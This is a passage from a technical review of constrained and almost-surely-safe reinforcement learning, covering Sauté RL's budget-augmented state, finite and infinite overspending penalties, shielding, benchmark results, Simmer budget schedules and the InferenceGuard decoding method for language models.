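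*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) also studies a task that never restarts, but it tracks violations directly. Its variable starts at 0, rises when a step uses more than its allowance, and falls when a step uses less. The next table compares the four variables on the costs 2, 0, 5 and 4. The cut-off $\nu$ is 6, and the last two rows allow 2.5 per step (10 over the four steps). The multiplier changes by a tenth of the amount each step is over or under its allowance, but can't fall below zero.

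| Variable added to the state | Start | After 2 | After 0 | After 5 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget (Sootla and colleagues) | 10 | 8 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| Distance to the cut-off (Chow and colleagues) | 6 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −5 |
| Multiplier (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accumulated violation (Yu and colleagues) | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 1 |

The first and last rows both end one unit over, but they differ at earlier steps. Sauté RL makes the whole allowance available at the start, while Yu and colleagues add to it at every step and let any unused allowance accumulate. The multiplier loses the unused allowance from the first two steps because it can't go below zero.

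### A guarantee for tasks that never restart

Yu and colleagues' paper, from September 2026, takes the extra state variable from Sauté RL but changes the penalty. They define a function $\Phi(z)$ that is zero when $z \le 0$, grows with the square of $z$ at first, and then rises in a straight line. Each step's reward becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$$

where $z'$ is the next value of $z$. Going further into violation lowers the reward and recovering raises it again. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the original reward minus $\Phi$ at the final $z$. Because $\Phi$ never becomes steeper than its straight part, the adjustment at any one step stays bounded, whereas an infinite penalty would make their analysis impossible.

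The constraint requires the long-run average violation to be at most zero. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation and the reward lost relative to the best policy after $T$ steps are both at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a constant of 1 would allow 100 units of violation after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. This guarantee is much weaker than a fixed budget kept with probability one, because the total violation can keep growing while the average per step shrinks towards zero.

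In return, it covers the learning period, since every step counts towards the total, whereas Sauté RL guarantees safety only after training has converged. The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, known reward and constraint functions, and a known margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. In simulations of 32,000 steps, violations grew more slowly than the number of steps under Yu and colleagues' algorithm, but in proportion to it under two earlier algorithms.

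### More than one budget

Sootla and colleagues treat only one constraint. A second, such as a limit on battery use alongside a limit on risk to people, needs its own remaining budget, so each further constraint adds a dimension to the state. This gives a neural network one more input, a small change for a simulated robot that already has 46. But the network must also be trained on different combinations of remaining budgets, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method, which adds nothing to the state, can learn from fewer samples.

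In a tabular problem where each budget has 101 possible levels, one constraint multiplies the number of states by 101, and three multiply it by about a million. When the safety costs are known, the agent doesn't have to learn about each of these states separately. Yu and colleagues, who have a single constraint, compute the next $z$ from a formula, so what the agent learns about the warehouse with a full budget also applies when the budget is nearly empty. The agent therefore needs less experience, but the planner still has to compute a value for every combination of state and budget level.

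McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more constraints, even finding a safe policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem is hard because saving on one budget can mean spending more of another. Suppose an agent has a list of jobs and must charge each job's cost to one of two budgets, each equal to half the total. It can stay within both only if the costs divide into two groups with equal sums, and no known method always finds such a division quickly when the list is long and the numbers are large.

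## When a penalty for overspending gives safety with probability one

A policy that takes the remaining budget as an input can still overspend, so Sauté RL also changes the task cost to penalize overspending. If the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy is almost surely safe under a few further conditions. But learning algorithms need a finite penalty, and with a finite penalty an optimal policy may still risk overspending.

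### The reshaped task cost

While the remaining budget $z$ is at least zero, the agent pays the ordinary task cost. Once $z$ is negative, every step has an infinite cost:

$$\tilde c(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} c(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ +\infty & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Sootla and colleagues then minimise the expected discounted total of $\tilde c$, with no separate constraint.

The cost of each step depends on $z$ *before* that step. The run with a budget of 10 and safety costs of 2, 0, 5 and 4 goes over budget at its fourth step, so the first infinite cost comes at the fifth. The theory assumes that runs never end, so there is always a next step where the penalty applies. In practice runs do end, so an implementation also has to check $z$ after the last step to penalize overspending there.

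The Lagrangian problem gives an infinite penalty to any policy that exceeds the budget on average, whereas Sauté RL gives one to any run that exceeds it. When nothing is random, a policy produces only one run from each starting state, so its average spending from that state is what that run spends, and Sootla and colleagues show that the two problems have the same optimal policies.

### Why an infinite penalty works

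Their Theorem 3 covers random environments. If an optimal policy for the reshaped problem has finite expected cost, that policy is also optimal for the original task under the almost-sure constraint.

Suppose a policy overspends with probability $p > 0$. Each over-budget run has infinite cost, and the other runs can't offset it because task costs are never negative. The expected cost is therefore infinite, however small $p$ is. Discounting doesn't change this, since any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. So a policy with finite expected cost must overspend with probability zero.

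The optimal policy also has the lowest expected task cost of any almost surely safe policy. For an almost surely safe policy, the expected reshaped cost equals the expected task cost, because the penalty applies with probability zero. If another safe policy had a lower expected task cost, it would also have a lower expected reshaped cost, and the optimal policy would not be optimal. In the warehouse, the short route has an infinite expected reshaped cost because it incurs the penalty one day in ten, while the long route costs 12, so the cart takes the long route.

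### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees safety only if a safe policy exists. If the cart's steering errors can be of any size, no route is certain to stay within budget, so every policy has an infinite expected cost. A policy that overspends once in a million days then ranks no better than one that overspends every day.

The theorem also requires the policy to be optimal, and a training run may not produce an optimal one. A policy that overspends once in 10,000 runs has an infinite expected cost, but its measured average cost over 1,000 simulated runs will usually be finite, so a training program may select it.

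*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of penalties for failure in control systems, leaves open whether a finite penalty can guarantee safety when a neural network approximates the value function. In the exact theory, a large enough penalty lowers the values of states from which failure is unavoidable and leaves the values of safe states unchanged. A network computes both sets of values with the same weights, so lowering one can change the other.

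The measured safety cost has to include the harm the designer wants to prevent. If the cart's sensor misses people crouching behind pallets, $z$ doesn't fall when the cart passes close to them. A policy can then be almost surely safe by the measured cost and still run someone over. It may even favour routes past the pallets, because passing close to people there adds no measured cost. Errors in a language model's cost model have the same effect.

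Finally, the penalty has to be infinite, which is impractical for learning. A single over-budget run makes the average cost infinite, so all unsafe policies get the same score and an algorithm can't rank them by how close they are to being safe. Sootla and colleagues therefore use a finite overspending penalty $n$ instead.

### A finite penalty puts a price on risk

Suppose a risky action saves 1 unit of task cost and leads to overspending with probability 0.001. If the agent pays the penalty once, the action changes the expected cost by

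$$-1 + 0.001\,n$$

This is negative until $n$ reaches 1,000. With $n = 100$, the action adds 0.1 in expected penalties and saves 1, so the optimal policy takes it. With $n = 10{,}000$, the expected penalty is 10 and the optimal policy avoids it. A risk $p$ is worth taking when $p$ is less than the saving divided by $n$, so for any $n$, a small enough risk is still worth taking. Even with a penalty of a million, the optimal policy accepts a 1 in 2 million chance of overspending to save 1 unit.

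In Sauté RL the penalty recurs, because $z$ stays negative once the budget is exhausted. Over an endless run the total is $n/(1-\gamma_c)$, which is $100n$ for a discount factor of 0.99, so the break-even value of $n$ falls from 1,000 to about 10. But an agent that overspends just before the end of a run receives the penalty only once, so the total penalty for the same risk is about 100 times smaller at the end of a long run than at the start. A policy that takes the time left as an input may therefore avoid a risk for most of the run and take it near the end.

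The penalty also doesn't depend on how far the run is over budget. An agent that has overspent by 1 unit gets the same penalty whether it causes 1,000 more units of harm or none, so the task cost gives it no incentive to limit further harm unless doing so ends the run sooner.

Designers can easily overlook how much risk a finite penalty accepts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated the crash rate at which each one scores driving the same as leaving the car parked. Nine functions came with enough detail for the calculation. Seven of them scored a trip that ends in a crash halfway above staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as that estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing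 video game, where crashes matter less.)

### When a finite penalty is enough

A finite penalty gives safety with probability one in problems where every chance of overspending is too large to be worth taking. In the warehouse, the short route saves 7 steps but overspends one day in ten. If the cart incurs the penalty $n$ once, without discounting, the long route is better for any $n$ above about 70, because the short route's expected penalty of $n/10$ then outweighs the 7 steps it saves.

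In a deterministic environment an action either makes overspending unavoidable or leaves a safe way to continue, so there are no small risks to trade off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) finds a sufficient penalty by comparing the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. Suppose task costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, and an unsafe action leads to overspending within $H$ steps. At best, the agent pays nothing for $H$ steps and then $n$ at every step after that, for a total of $\gamma_c^H n/(1-\gamma_c)$. After a safe action, it can continue safely and pay at most 1 per step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma_c)$. The safe action is therefore always better if

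$$n > \frac{1}{\gamma_c^H}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 2.8 is enough if overspending happens within 100 steps. If it can take 500 steps, the penalty has to exceed 152, because discounting shrinks a late penalty.

Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth when the agent receives the penalty only once. In their example, a robot loses reward while it drives along a shelf and gains reward while it falls off. For one choice of shelf length, speed and discounting, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and about 295 if it takes five.

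Random environments can need much larger penalties. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state and derive a sufficient penalty of

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

The first factor is the range of rewards per step, and $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of the task under any policy. $C$ measures the smallest nonzero difference between two policies' probabilities of ending safely, and equals 1 in a deterministic task. With a reward range of 1 and $D = 20$, the penalty is 20 if $C = 1$ and 2,000 if $C = 0.01$. The penalty grows without limit as $C$ approaches zero. It guarantees only the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending, which may be above zero.

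A designer who accepts some risk can't choose how much by lowering $n$. In the example with a break-even point of 1,000, the optimal policy always takes the risky action when $n$ is below 1,000 and never takes it when $n$ is above. At exactly 1,000, the expected cost is the same whether the policy takes the action always, never or half the time. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example in which the best policy within a small risk limit has to randomise. That policy is optimal at only one value of the penalty, and at that value a policy that fails every time is also optimal.

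### What happens as the penalty grows

Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal value function $V_n^*$ rises towards $V_\infty^*$, the optimal value function with an infinite penalty, as $n$ grows. The lowest expected cost achievable with a finite penalty therefore approaches the cost of the best safe policy.

The cost of the best safe policy also limits how often the optimal policy can overspend. That policy pays no penalties, so its cost is the same for every $n$, and the optimal policy for a given $n$ can't cost more. Since task costs are never negative, the expected penalty alone can't exceed $V_\infty^*$. If the agent pays the penalty once, without discounting, this gives

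$$P(\text{overspending}) \le \frac{V_\infty^*}{n}$$

The cart's best safe route costs 12, so with $n = 1{,}000$ an optimal policy overspends in at most 1.2% of runs. This upper bound shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero.

The actual probability may never reach zero either. Suppose the cart can choose how far to cut a corner, from $x = 0$ (not at all) to $x = 1$. Its task cost is $1 - x$, and it overspends with probability $x^2$. If it pays the penalty once, its expected cost is

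$$1 - x + n x^2$$

For $n \ge 1/2$, the best choice is $x = 1/(2n)$, which gives an expected cost of $1 - 1/(4n)$. As $n$ grows, this approaches 1, the cost of not cutting the corner. But for every finite $n$, the optimal policy cuts the corner slightly and overspends with probability $1/(4n^2)$. With $n = 100$, its expected cost is 0.9975, which is 0.25% below the limit, and it overspends on average once in 40,000 runs.

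Convergence of the values doesn't show that the policy for any particular $n$ is almost surely safe. Sootla and colleagues write that for large $n$ the policy will often approximate the almost surely safe policy well, but that in some settings it may not. Their theorem doesn't give a value of $n$ that is large enough.

Choosing a very large $n$ makes learning harder. Suppose that before each update an algorithm makes 100 runs using the action with a 0.001 risk of overspending. In about 90% of these batches no run overspends, so the action appears to save 1 without any penalty, however large $n$ is. In the other batches, the average penalty is at least $n/100$, which is 1,000 for $n = 100{,}000$. Most updates therefore slightly favour the action, while a few include a huge penalty. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty coefficients can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too conservative,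 and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning. In one of Sauté RL's tests, the largest values of $n$ led to more violations than a moderate value.

### Blocking actions instead of penalising them

A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that could break a safety rule. It would block the action with a 0.001 risk of overspending, no matter how much task cost that action saved. Castellano and colleagues' masking rule could serve as a shield for a safety budget, since it excludes every action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget.

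With a penalty, the agent only has to observe the safety cost of each step it takes. It can start without knowing how people move around the warehouse. But it learns that an aisle is dangerous by overspending there, so the safety guarantee can't cover training.

Before the agent acts, a shield needs a model of which outcomes are possible, though for an almost-sure constraint the model doesn't need their probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which builds shields automatically from formal safety rules, argues that at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable. With a correct model, even an untrained policy is safe, so safety no longer depends on whether training finds the optimum or how large the penalty is. The safety cost must still be correct, and there must be a safe action, because a shield with no safe action to allow would have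 to block everything.

Both approaches can use an enlarged state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and uses the enlarged state to restrict the agent's actions. For problems with finitely many states and known safety dynamics, the method guarantees that the agent meets its safety requirement during and after training.

Designers seldom know the required dynamics, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Its method estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and builds a shield for the worst case within those ranges. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a model of the environment while the agent is running and switches to a prepared backup policy when necessary. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model, but its guarantee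 depends on the accuracy of a learned critic, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

A shield built from samples can't by itself establish safety with probability one, because no number of trials proves that an outcome is impossible. To rule out an outcome, the designer needs some other reason to believe it can't happen, such as a mechanical stop that limits how far the cart can steer.

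## Results in simulated control tasks

Sauté RL tests policies trained with a finite penalty for a finite time, so the theorem for infinite penalties doesn't guarantee that they are safe. Sootla and colleagues measured how often these policies went over budget in four kinds of task.

| Task | Goal | Source of safety cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | Swing a hanging pole upright | Pole angles around 25° from upright | 30 |
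| Double pendulum | Balance two jointed poles | Angles of the first pole around 25° from upright | 40 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Arm inside an unsafe region | 10 |
| Safety Gym | Drive a robot to a goal | Each step inside a hazard area | 20 |

Sootla and colleagues added Sauté RL to five learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) learn directly from trial and error, while MBPO and PETS also learn a model of the environment. They compared these with Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC; constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds a limit on average cost into each policy update; and a conditional-value-at-risk method that limits the mean cost of the worst 1% of runs. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran each policy 100 times, or 25 times for PETS.

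### Pendulum swing-up

PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget of 30 in every evaluation run when combined with Sauté RL. The Lagrangian versions and CPO each exceeded it in some runs. Sauté SAC had the best overall results, but Sauté TRPO lost the least task performance relative to its Lagrangian version, so Sootla and colleagues used TRPO for the remaining tasks. MBPO and PETS also stayed within budget with Sauté RL, but lost some performance.

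Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one, but a test with no violations can't establish that. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of going over budget, 500 runs all stay within it with probability $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 0.6%. For the 125 runs with PETS, it is 2.4%. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

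Even the 0.6% is optimistic, because the 500 runs come from only five trained policies. For any one policy, 100 runs without a violation give an upper bound of about 3%. The five policies are also only five trials of the training process, so if all five pass the test, the process could still produce a failing policy up to 45% of the time.

### Double pendulum

In the double pendulum, balancing uses up the safety budget. The safety cost per step peaks at 1 when the first pole leans 25° to one side and falls linearly to 0 at 50° on either side of that angle. Each step with the pole upright therefore has a safety cost of 0.5, so a budget of 40 allows about 80 such steps in a run of up to 200.

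CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO kept the average cost within budget, but their costs varied widely between runs. Their policies favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others. For example, a policy would have an average cost of about 40 if it balanced the poles for all 200 steps from 40% of the starting positions, at a cost of about 100 each time, and let them fall at once from the rest. Some of the actual runs resembled those of unconstrained TRPO.

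This spread is possible because the constraint averages over starting positions. The simulated pendulum is deterministic, so the spread doesn't come from chance during a run. Sauté RL applies the budget to every run, whatever its starting position, and had the best overall results on this task.

### Reacher and Safety Gym

On reacher, 99% of Sauté TRPO's runs had a safety cost of 9.12 or less, within the budget of 10. The corresponding figures were 13.18 for CPO, 14.85 for Lagrangian TRPO and 17.41 for the conditional-value-at-risk version. Sauté TRPO's task score was less than 1% worse than unconstrained TRPO's. However, none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task, which weakens the comparison.

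Sootla and colleagues tested two simulated robots, Point and Car, in Safety Gym. The next table gives task scores and safety costs from runs collected during training. Each safety entry gives the mean cost, followed by the costs that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed.

| Method | Point: task score | Point: safety cost | Car: task score | Car: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | 2.89 | 16.18 / 52 / 55 | 2.96 | 19.88 / 52 / 68 |
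| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.19 / 0 / 0 | 2.81 | 0.22 / 0 / 0 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 / 52 / 58 | 2.91 | 16.75 / 53 / 73 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 2.96 | 19.21 / 52 / 55 | 2.91 | 16.65 / 51 / 64 |
| Conditional value at risk | 2.90 | 0.93 / 0 / 33 | 2.72 | 1.02 / 0 / 39 |

At least 99% of Sauté TRPO's runs had no safety cost. The rest had high costs. For the Car robot, the mean cost over all runs was 0.22, so the runs with any cost, at most 1% of the total, averaged at least 22, which is over the budget of 20. In a separate evaluation of the saved policies, a few Sauté runs again exceeded the budget. Most of the others scored as well as Lagrangian TRPO's runs, but a few gave up task reward, apparently to stay safe, which lowered the average score.

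The comparison with the average-cost methods is less informative than it looks, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. Unconstrained TRPO therefore already met the expected-cost constraint, and CPO and Lagrangian TRPO could meet it without behaving much differently. The table doesn't show how these methods would do with a tighter limit on the mean. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté TRPO for this task but left unconstrained TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO at their default settings. On the double pendulum and reacher, they had tuned Lagrangian TRPO instead.

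### An independent test

Sootla and colleagues kept the hazard area in a fixed place because a random layout might leave the robot no safe route. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested Sauté RL on the standard tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a related benchmark, and kept its random layouts. They used a public implementation based on PPO, trained it five times per task with a budget of 25, and ran each policy 1,000 times.

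The mean safety cost was above the budget of 25 on 6 of the 16 navigation tasks, so some runs on those tasks must have exceeded it. The highest mean was 40, on a task in which a car-like robot has to press buttons. This was the only one of the six tasks where the 95% confidence interval was entirely above 25, so the long-run average on the other five could still be within budget. On the remaining ten tasks the mean was below 25, but individual runs may still have exceeded the budget.

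Task performance was often poor as well. On the simplest goal task with the Point robot, Sauté PPO and Lagrangian PPO had the same mean safety cost, 21.1, but Sauté PPO's return (total reward) was 6.2 and Lagrangian PPO's was 16.0. Sauté PPO did better on six tasks where the safety cost comes from moving too fast. Its mean cost on these tasks ranged from 12.5 to 20.4, and its return was higher than Lagrangian PPO's on two of them.

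Layouts without a safe route are unlikely to explain the worst result, because one version of Moghimi and Ávila Pires's method went over budget in only 3.6% of runs on the same button task. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tuned the baselines' discount factor and learning rate but left most other settings at their defaults, so poor settings are a more plausible explanation. They also criticise the flat overspending penalty, which gives a learning algorithm little information about how to reduce a violation.

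*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a similar problem with existing methods that learn without a model of the environment. According to the paper, when the limit on safety cost is zero, these methods either exceed it or achieve very low task performance.

### What each part of the method contributes

Sootla and colleagues removed the two parts of Sauté RL one at a time. Without the overspending penalty, the double-pendulum policy behaved much like unconstrained TRPO. When they instead removed the remaining budget from the state, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed considerably worse on the task.

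In pendulum swing-up, removing the budget from the state made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each step was similar across runs. A researcher who tested only on this task could conclude that including the budget was unnecessary.

They also varied the penalty $n$ on the double pendulum, with a budget of 40.

| Penalty $n$ | Mean task score | Range of the middle 90% of task scores | Safety cost that 95% of runs did not exceed |
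|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 61–87 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 64–83 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 73–91 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 80–89 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 67–87 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 67–86 | 39.5 |

Even $n = 0$ discourages overspending, because each step normally earns a reward of up to 1 and an agent that has overspent earns nothing. For every $n$, at least 95% of runs stayed within budget, so any differences in safety are in the worst 5%. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training, since such penalties are far larger than the reward of at most 1 per step.

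Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran a similar comparison with their own method on a task where the Car robot drives to a goal. One version limits the average cost, and the other limits the average *excess* over the budget to a tiny tolerance. If the tolerance were zero, the second limit would be the almost-sure constraint, because the excess is never negative and can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. All versions in the table had a budget of 25.

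| Remaining budget in the state? | What the constraint limits | Return | Mean safety cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Yes | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes | Average excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Adding the budget to the state did not reduce violations when the constraint still applied to the average cost. Changing the constraint reduced violations from about a third of runs to fewer than 1 in 100, and lowered the return by 18%.

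### Using one policy with several budgets

To test whether a policy can switch budgets without retraining, Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, but a few runs exceeded the budget. This isn't surprising, because during training the remaining budget was 40 only after the policy had used 20, and it was never 80.

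Policies trained on budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 stayed within the test budgets more reliably than the policies trained only at a budget of 60.

Training on many budgets can be less safe than training only on the one used in the test. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained the excess-limiting version in the last row of the table only on the test budget of 25, and it went over budget in 0.7% of runs. When they trained the same version on random budgets from 0 to 30, it went over budget in 9.4% of runs, although its return rose from 30.1 to 33.3.

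### Violations during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. This may be acceptable in a simulator, and Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. But the lack of protection during training is a serious limitation for a robot that learns among people.

In their follow-up on safe exploration, Sootla and colleagues reduce these violations with Simmer, which starts with a small safety budget and gradually raises it. They had noticed that training with a small budget usually led to a smaller initial burst of safety costs. Simmer can also lower the budget if violations occur.

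One version, PI Simmer, uses a standard feedback controller. The designer sets a reference budget $d_k^{\text{ref}}$ for each training epoch $k$. The controller subtracts the highest cost of any run in that epoch from the reference to get an error $e_k$, and then sets the next budget:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \mathrm{clip}\Big(K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_i e_i,\; -\delta d,\; \delta d\Big)$$

The first term responds to the current error, and the second responds to the sum of recent errors. The clip function limits the change in any one epoch to $\delta d$. In the pendulum test, $K_p$ was 0.01 and $K_i$ was 0.005. If a run went 10 units over the reference in the first epoch, this basic rule would lower the budget by 0.15. If every epoch had the same error, the tenth reduction would be 0.6.

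The other version, Q Simmer, learns when to lower the budget by one level, keep it or raise it. When costs are well over the current budget, it receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget and −1 for keeping or raising it. When costs are well below the budget, it receives 2 for raising it, 1 for keeping it and −1 for lowering it.

In pendulum swing-up, both versions of Simmer had far fewer violating runs during training than Sauté PPO with a fixed budget. PI Simmer had the fewest, but it needs a schedule set in advance. Neither version avoided the burst of violations at the start, which Sootla and colleagues consider inevitable without further assumptions about the environment.

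Further tests on six Safety Gym tasks used a simple schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 every 200 epochs. These tests constrained the *average* cost and used the PID version of the Lagrangian method, so they are not evidence about safety with probability one.

| Task | Safety cost per 1,000 training steps, fixed budget | Same, with the schedule | Final return, fixed budget | Same, with the schedule |
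|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25.1 | 17.7 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| Point, buttons | 25.6 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Point, pushing | 22.8 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Car, goal | 25.5 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| Car, buttons | 25.5 | 18.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Car, pushing | 20.1 | 14.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The schedule cut the safety cost of training by 22% to 30%. Most of this reduction probably follows from the smaller budgets. If each of the four levels lasted equally long, the average budget was 17.5, 30% below 25 and close to the measured cost on five of the six tasks. The useful finding is that the stricter start did little harm to the final return on most tasks, though it lowered the Car robot's return on the goal task by about 13%. Sootla and colleagues add that the method needs more training data because it effectively learns a series of policies.

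More recent papers report larger reductions in safety violations. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to keep every policy during training within a limit on *expected* cost. In its test, less than 0.4% of policies violated the limit when each estimate used 10 runs, and none did when each used 400. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns which actions still leave a safe way to continue. On a pole-balancing cart and a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods, with similar or better task performance.

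## How InferenceGuard applies a safety budget to decoding

InferenceGuard, introduced in a February 2025 preprint by Ji and colleagues, keeps Sauté RL's safety budget but replaces policy training with a search, leaving the language model unchanged. For each prompt, it samples many pieces of text from the base model, scores them, and builds a response from pieces that leave some of the budget unspent.

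### Costs, budget and penalty

Each token has a safety cost that depends on the prompt and the text before it. For example, the word "kill" can be harmless in advice about a frozen computer program but have a high cost in a threat. Every response starts with a budget $z$ of 10, which InferenceGuard updates after each token using the rule from Sauté RL. The preprint lists a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.999, so discounting has little effect. The 128th token, the last in the longest responses Ji and colleagues allow, still counts for 88% of its cost.

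The same safety budget is stricter for longer answers. A budget of 10 allows an average safety cost of about 0.08 per token over 128 tokens, but 0.5 over 20 tokens. A decoder can therefore stay within budget by producing very short answers. Ji and colleagues saw this when they added a safety term to ARGS, an existing method that chooses one token at a time. Most of its answers became very short.

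The task cost is the reward model's score with the sign flipped, and the program charges it only once the response is complete. If a response can have at most $T$ tokens, its total cost is

$$\begin{cases} \gamma^T c_{\text{task}} & \text{if } z_T > 0 \\ n & \text{if } z_T \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the overspending penalty. Because this formula uses the budget left *after* the last token, a response can't escape the penalty by overspending at the very end.

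Until the budget runs out, a response that has used 9.9 units has the same task cost as one that has used none, so the remaining budget can affect a choice only if the decoder looks ahead. Ji and colleagues added the remaining budget to ARGS and RE-Control, which both steer a model token by token, but this didn't help. The budget didn't affect which tokens these methods chose until it was gone, and by then they couldn't recover. InferenceGuard looks ahead by sampling whole blocks of text, and it can also use a critic to predict how an unfinished response will end.

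Ji and colleagues assume that safety costs are never negative, and they call this assumption natural for language models. But several of the average costs in their results are below zero, and they don't mention setting the cost model's negative scores to zero. If the program subtracts these scores from the budget unchanged, a polite paragraph's negative scores can offset the cost of a harmful sentence.

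### Why the critic uses the model's internal states

A critic could take the text itself as input, but it would then have to be a language model in its own right. Ji and colleagues instead use numbers that the base model has already computed. For every token, the base model stores vectors called *keys* and *values*, through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. It also computes a final vector from which it derives the logits. Writing $h_t$ for all the stored keys and values and $o_t$ for the final vector, one step of generation is

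$$(h_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f(h_t, y_t), \qquad y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W o_t)$$

Here $f$ is the layers of the model and $W$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. Given $h_t$, $o_t$ and the next token, the model can continue without reprocessing the earlier text. These states therefore contain everything that determines the probability of each continuation under the base model, which a critic needs to predict the ending. Using them keeps the critic small and fast. The remaining budget $z_t$ goes into the critic unchanged.

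### What the two theorems claim

The critic's inputs are internal states, but the safety constraint applies to text. Ji and colleagues connect the two with a function $\phi$ that maps each unfinished text to its internal states. They define a second decision process, in which the state consists of $h$, $o$ and $z$, and require its costs to match those of the text:

$$\bar c_n(\phi(\text{text}), z, y) = \tilde c_n(\text{text}, z, y)$$

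They require the transitions to match in the same way.

Theorem 1 has three parts. First, for any finite penalty, the Bellman equation holds on the internal states, so an optimal policy needs only $h$, $o$ and $z$. Second, the optimal values rise towards those for an infinite penalty as the penalty grows. Third, a policy that is optimal on the internal states is also optimal on text, provided the program converts the text with $\phi$ before applying the policy.

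The first two parts adapt results from Sauté RL to a finite set of actions. The third is new, but it follows almost directly from the requirement that the costs and transitions match. Suppose two unfinished texts had the same internal states, and the same next token had a safety cost of 1 after the first text and 12 after the second. No function of the internal states could give both costs, so this case would violate the requirement, which the theorem assumes is met.

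That assumption is plausible, since $h_t$ keeps a separate record for every earlier token and two different texts are unlikely to produce identical records. But even if the internal states contain enough information to work out the costs, a small network may not learn to do so accurately.

Theorem 2 extends Sauté RL's safety result to text, using the same argument. A policy is almost surely safe if it is optimal under the infinite penalty and has a finite expected cost. The theorem does not involve the critic or the search.

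The cost function in the preprint doesn't quite meet the theorems' conditions. Theorem 1 requires costs that are never negative, but the task cost is minus the reward, so it is negative for any answer with a positive reward. Adding a large enough constant to every task cost fixes this. The theorem also requires the cost to take the lower value wherever it jumps. It jumps at $z = 0$, where Ji and colleagues apply the penalty, which is the higher value. Their constraint allows a response to use exactly 10 units, so applying the ordinary task cost at $z = 0$ would satisfy the condition and also match the constraint. Neither problem matters for text of limited length, because there are then only finitely many states and the Bellman equation holds without any continuity condition.

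### Training the critic

The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the 7-billion-parameter models that Ji and colleagues steer with it. It outputs $f_1$, the predicted probability that some budget will remain at the end of the response, and $f_2$, the predicted final task cost.

To get training data, Ji and colleagues took the training prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for testing the safety of language models, and sampled five responses to each from the base model. The dataset has 37,400 training samples, so this gives up to 187,000 responses per base model. They scored the responses and trained the critic to predict the final result from every position in each one:

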